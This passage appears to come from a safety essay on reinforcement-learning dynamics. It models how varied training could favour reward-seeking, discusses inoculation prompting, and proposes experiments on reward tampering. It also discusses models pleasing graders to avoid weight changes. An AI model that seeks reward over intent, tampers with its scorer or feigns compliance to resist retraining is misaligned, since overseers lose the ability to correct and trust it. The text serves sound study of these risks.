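Training can raise this by increasing $p$ or by improving $v$. Take $p=0.001$, $u=0.8$ and $v=0.3$. If the probability and the skill are both S-shaped functions of an underlying parameter and learn equally fast, the initial pressure on them is

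$$p(1-p)(u-v)\approx0.0005\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-p)\,v(1-v)\approx0.21.$$

The pressure to improve the local skill is about 420 times as strong, so the skill can catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. But suppose the model trains in 1,000 such environments, and reward-seeking transfers fully between them while local skills don't transfer at all. The pressures towards reward-seeking then add up to about 0.5, more than the 0.21 for each local skill. A model that is less likely to reason about reward at the start needs more environments for this to happen. *Physics of RL* finds that this relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

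The essay acknowledges that its assumptions are unrealistic. For example, it sorts every attempt into one of two types and assumes that local skills don't help a model that reasons about reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a more general framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues, including coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several reinforcement learning setups.

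*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, but the same reasoning applies to other strategies that work across environments, such as doing arithmetic or, if the graders reward it, doing what the developers intended. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training favors about equally, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can try to make the intended motivation do almost as well in training as these. In one method, inoculation prompting, they give the model instructions during training that permit the behavior the grader rewards by mistake, so the model can follow its instructions and still receive the reward.

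To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, using equal computing power, and compare how strongly each copy sides with its grader. They would need several runs at each number of environments, since the results for o3 and Olmo may differ for reasons unrelated to variety.

### From pleasing a grader to maximizing reward

Even a model that reliably sides with its grader might not resemble AIXI very closely. AIXI maximizes total reward over the whole future it cares about, so it would give up reward now to get more later, and would take control of its reward if that increased the total. Højmark and colleagues mostly used short programming tasks, which don't show whether a model plans this way. They also treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some kinds of situations and not others.

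Their measure also does not distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that pleases graders to protect a different goal, for instance by avoiding changes to its weights. The difference would matter once the graders lost their influence. A model that wanted reward would still have a reason to secure it, while one that had pleased graders only to protect another goal could stop pleasing them.

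Longer tasks could test for planning. After learning from documents what the grader rewards, a model could choose between a small reward now and a larger one many steps later. Researchers could vary the later reward's size and delay while keeping the users' wishes and the task's wording the same. A maximizer's choices should track size and delay even in unfamiliar tasks, whereas a model that habitually satisfies whatever grader is mentioned would have no reason to respond to them consistently.

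Researchers could also let the model replace the program that scores it, in a sealed test environment. Some copies would believe that replacing it increases their reward, and others that it has no effect. If only the first group replaced the program, and did so even when this delayed the task, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about agents that take control of their reward would apply more directly to trained models.
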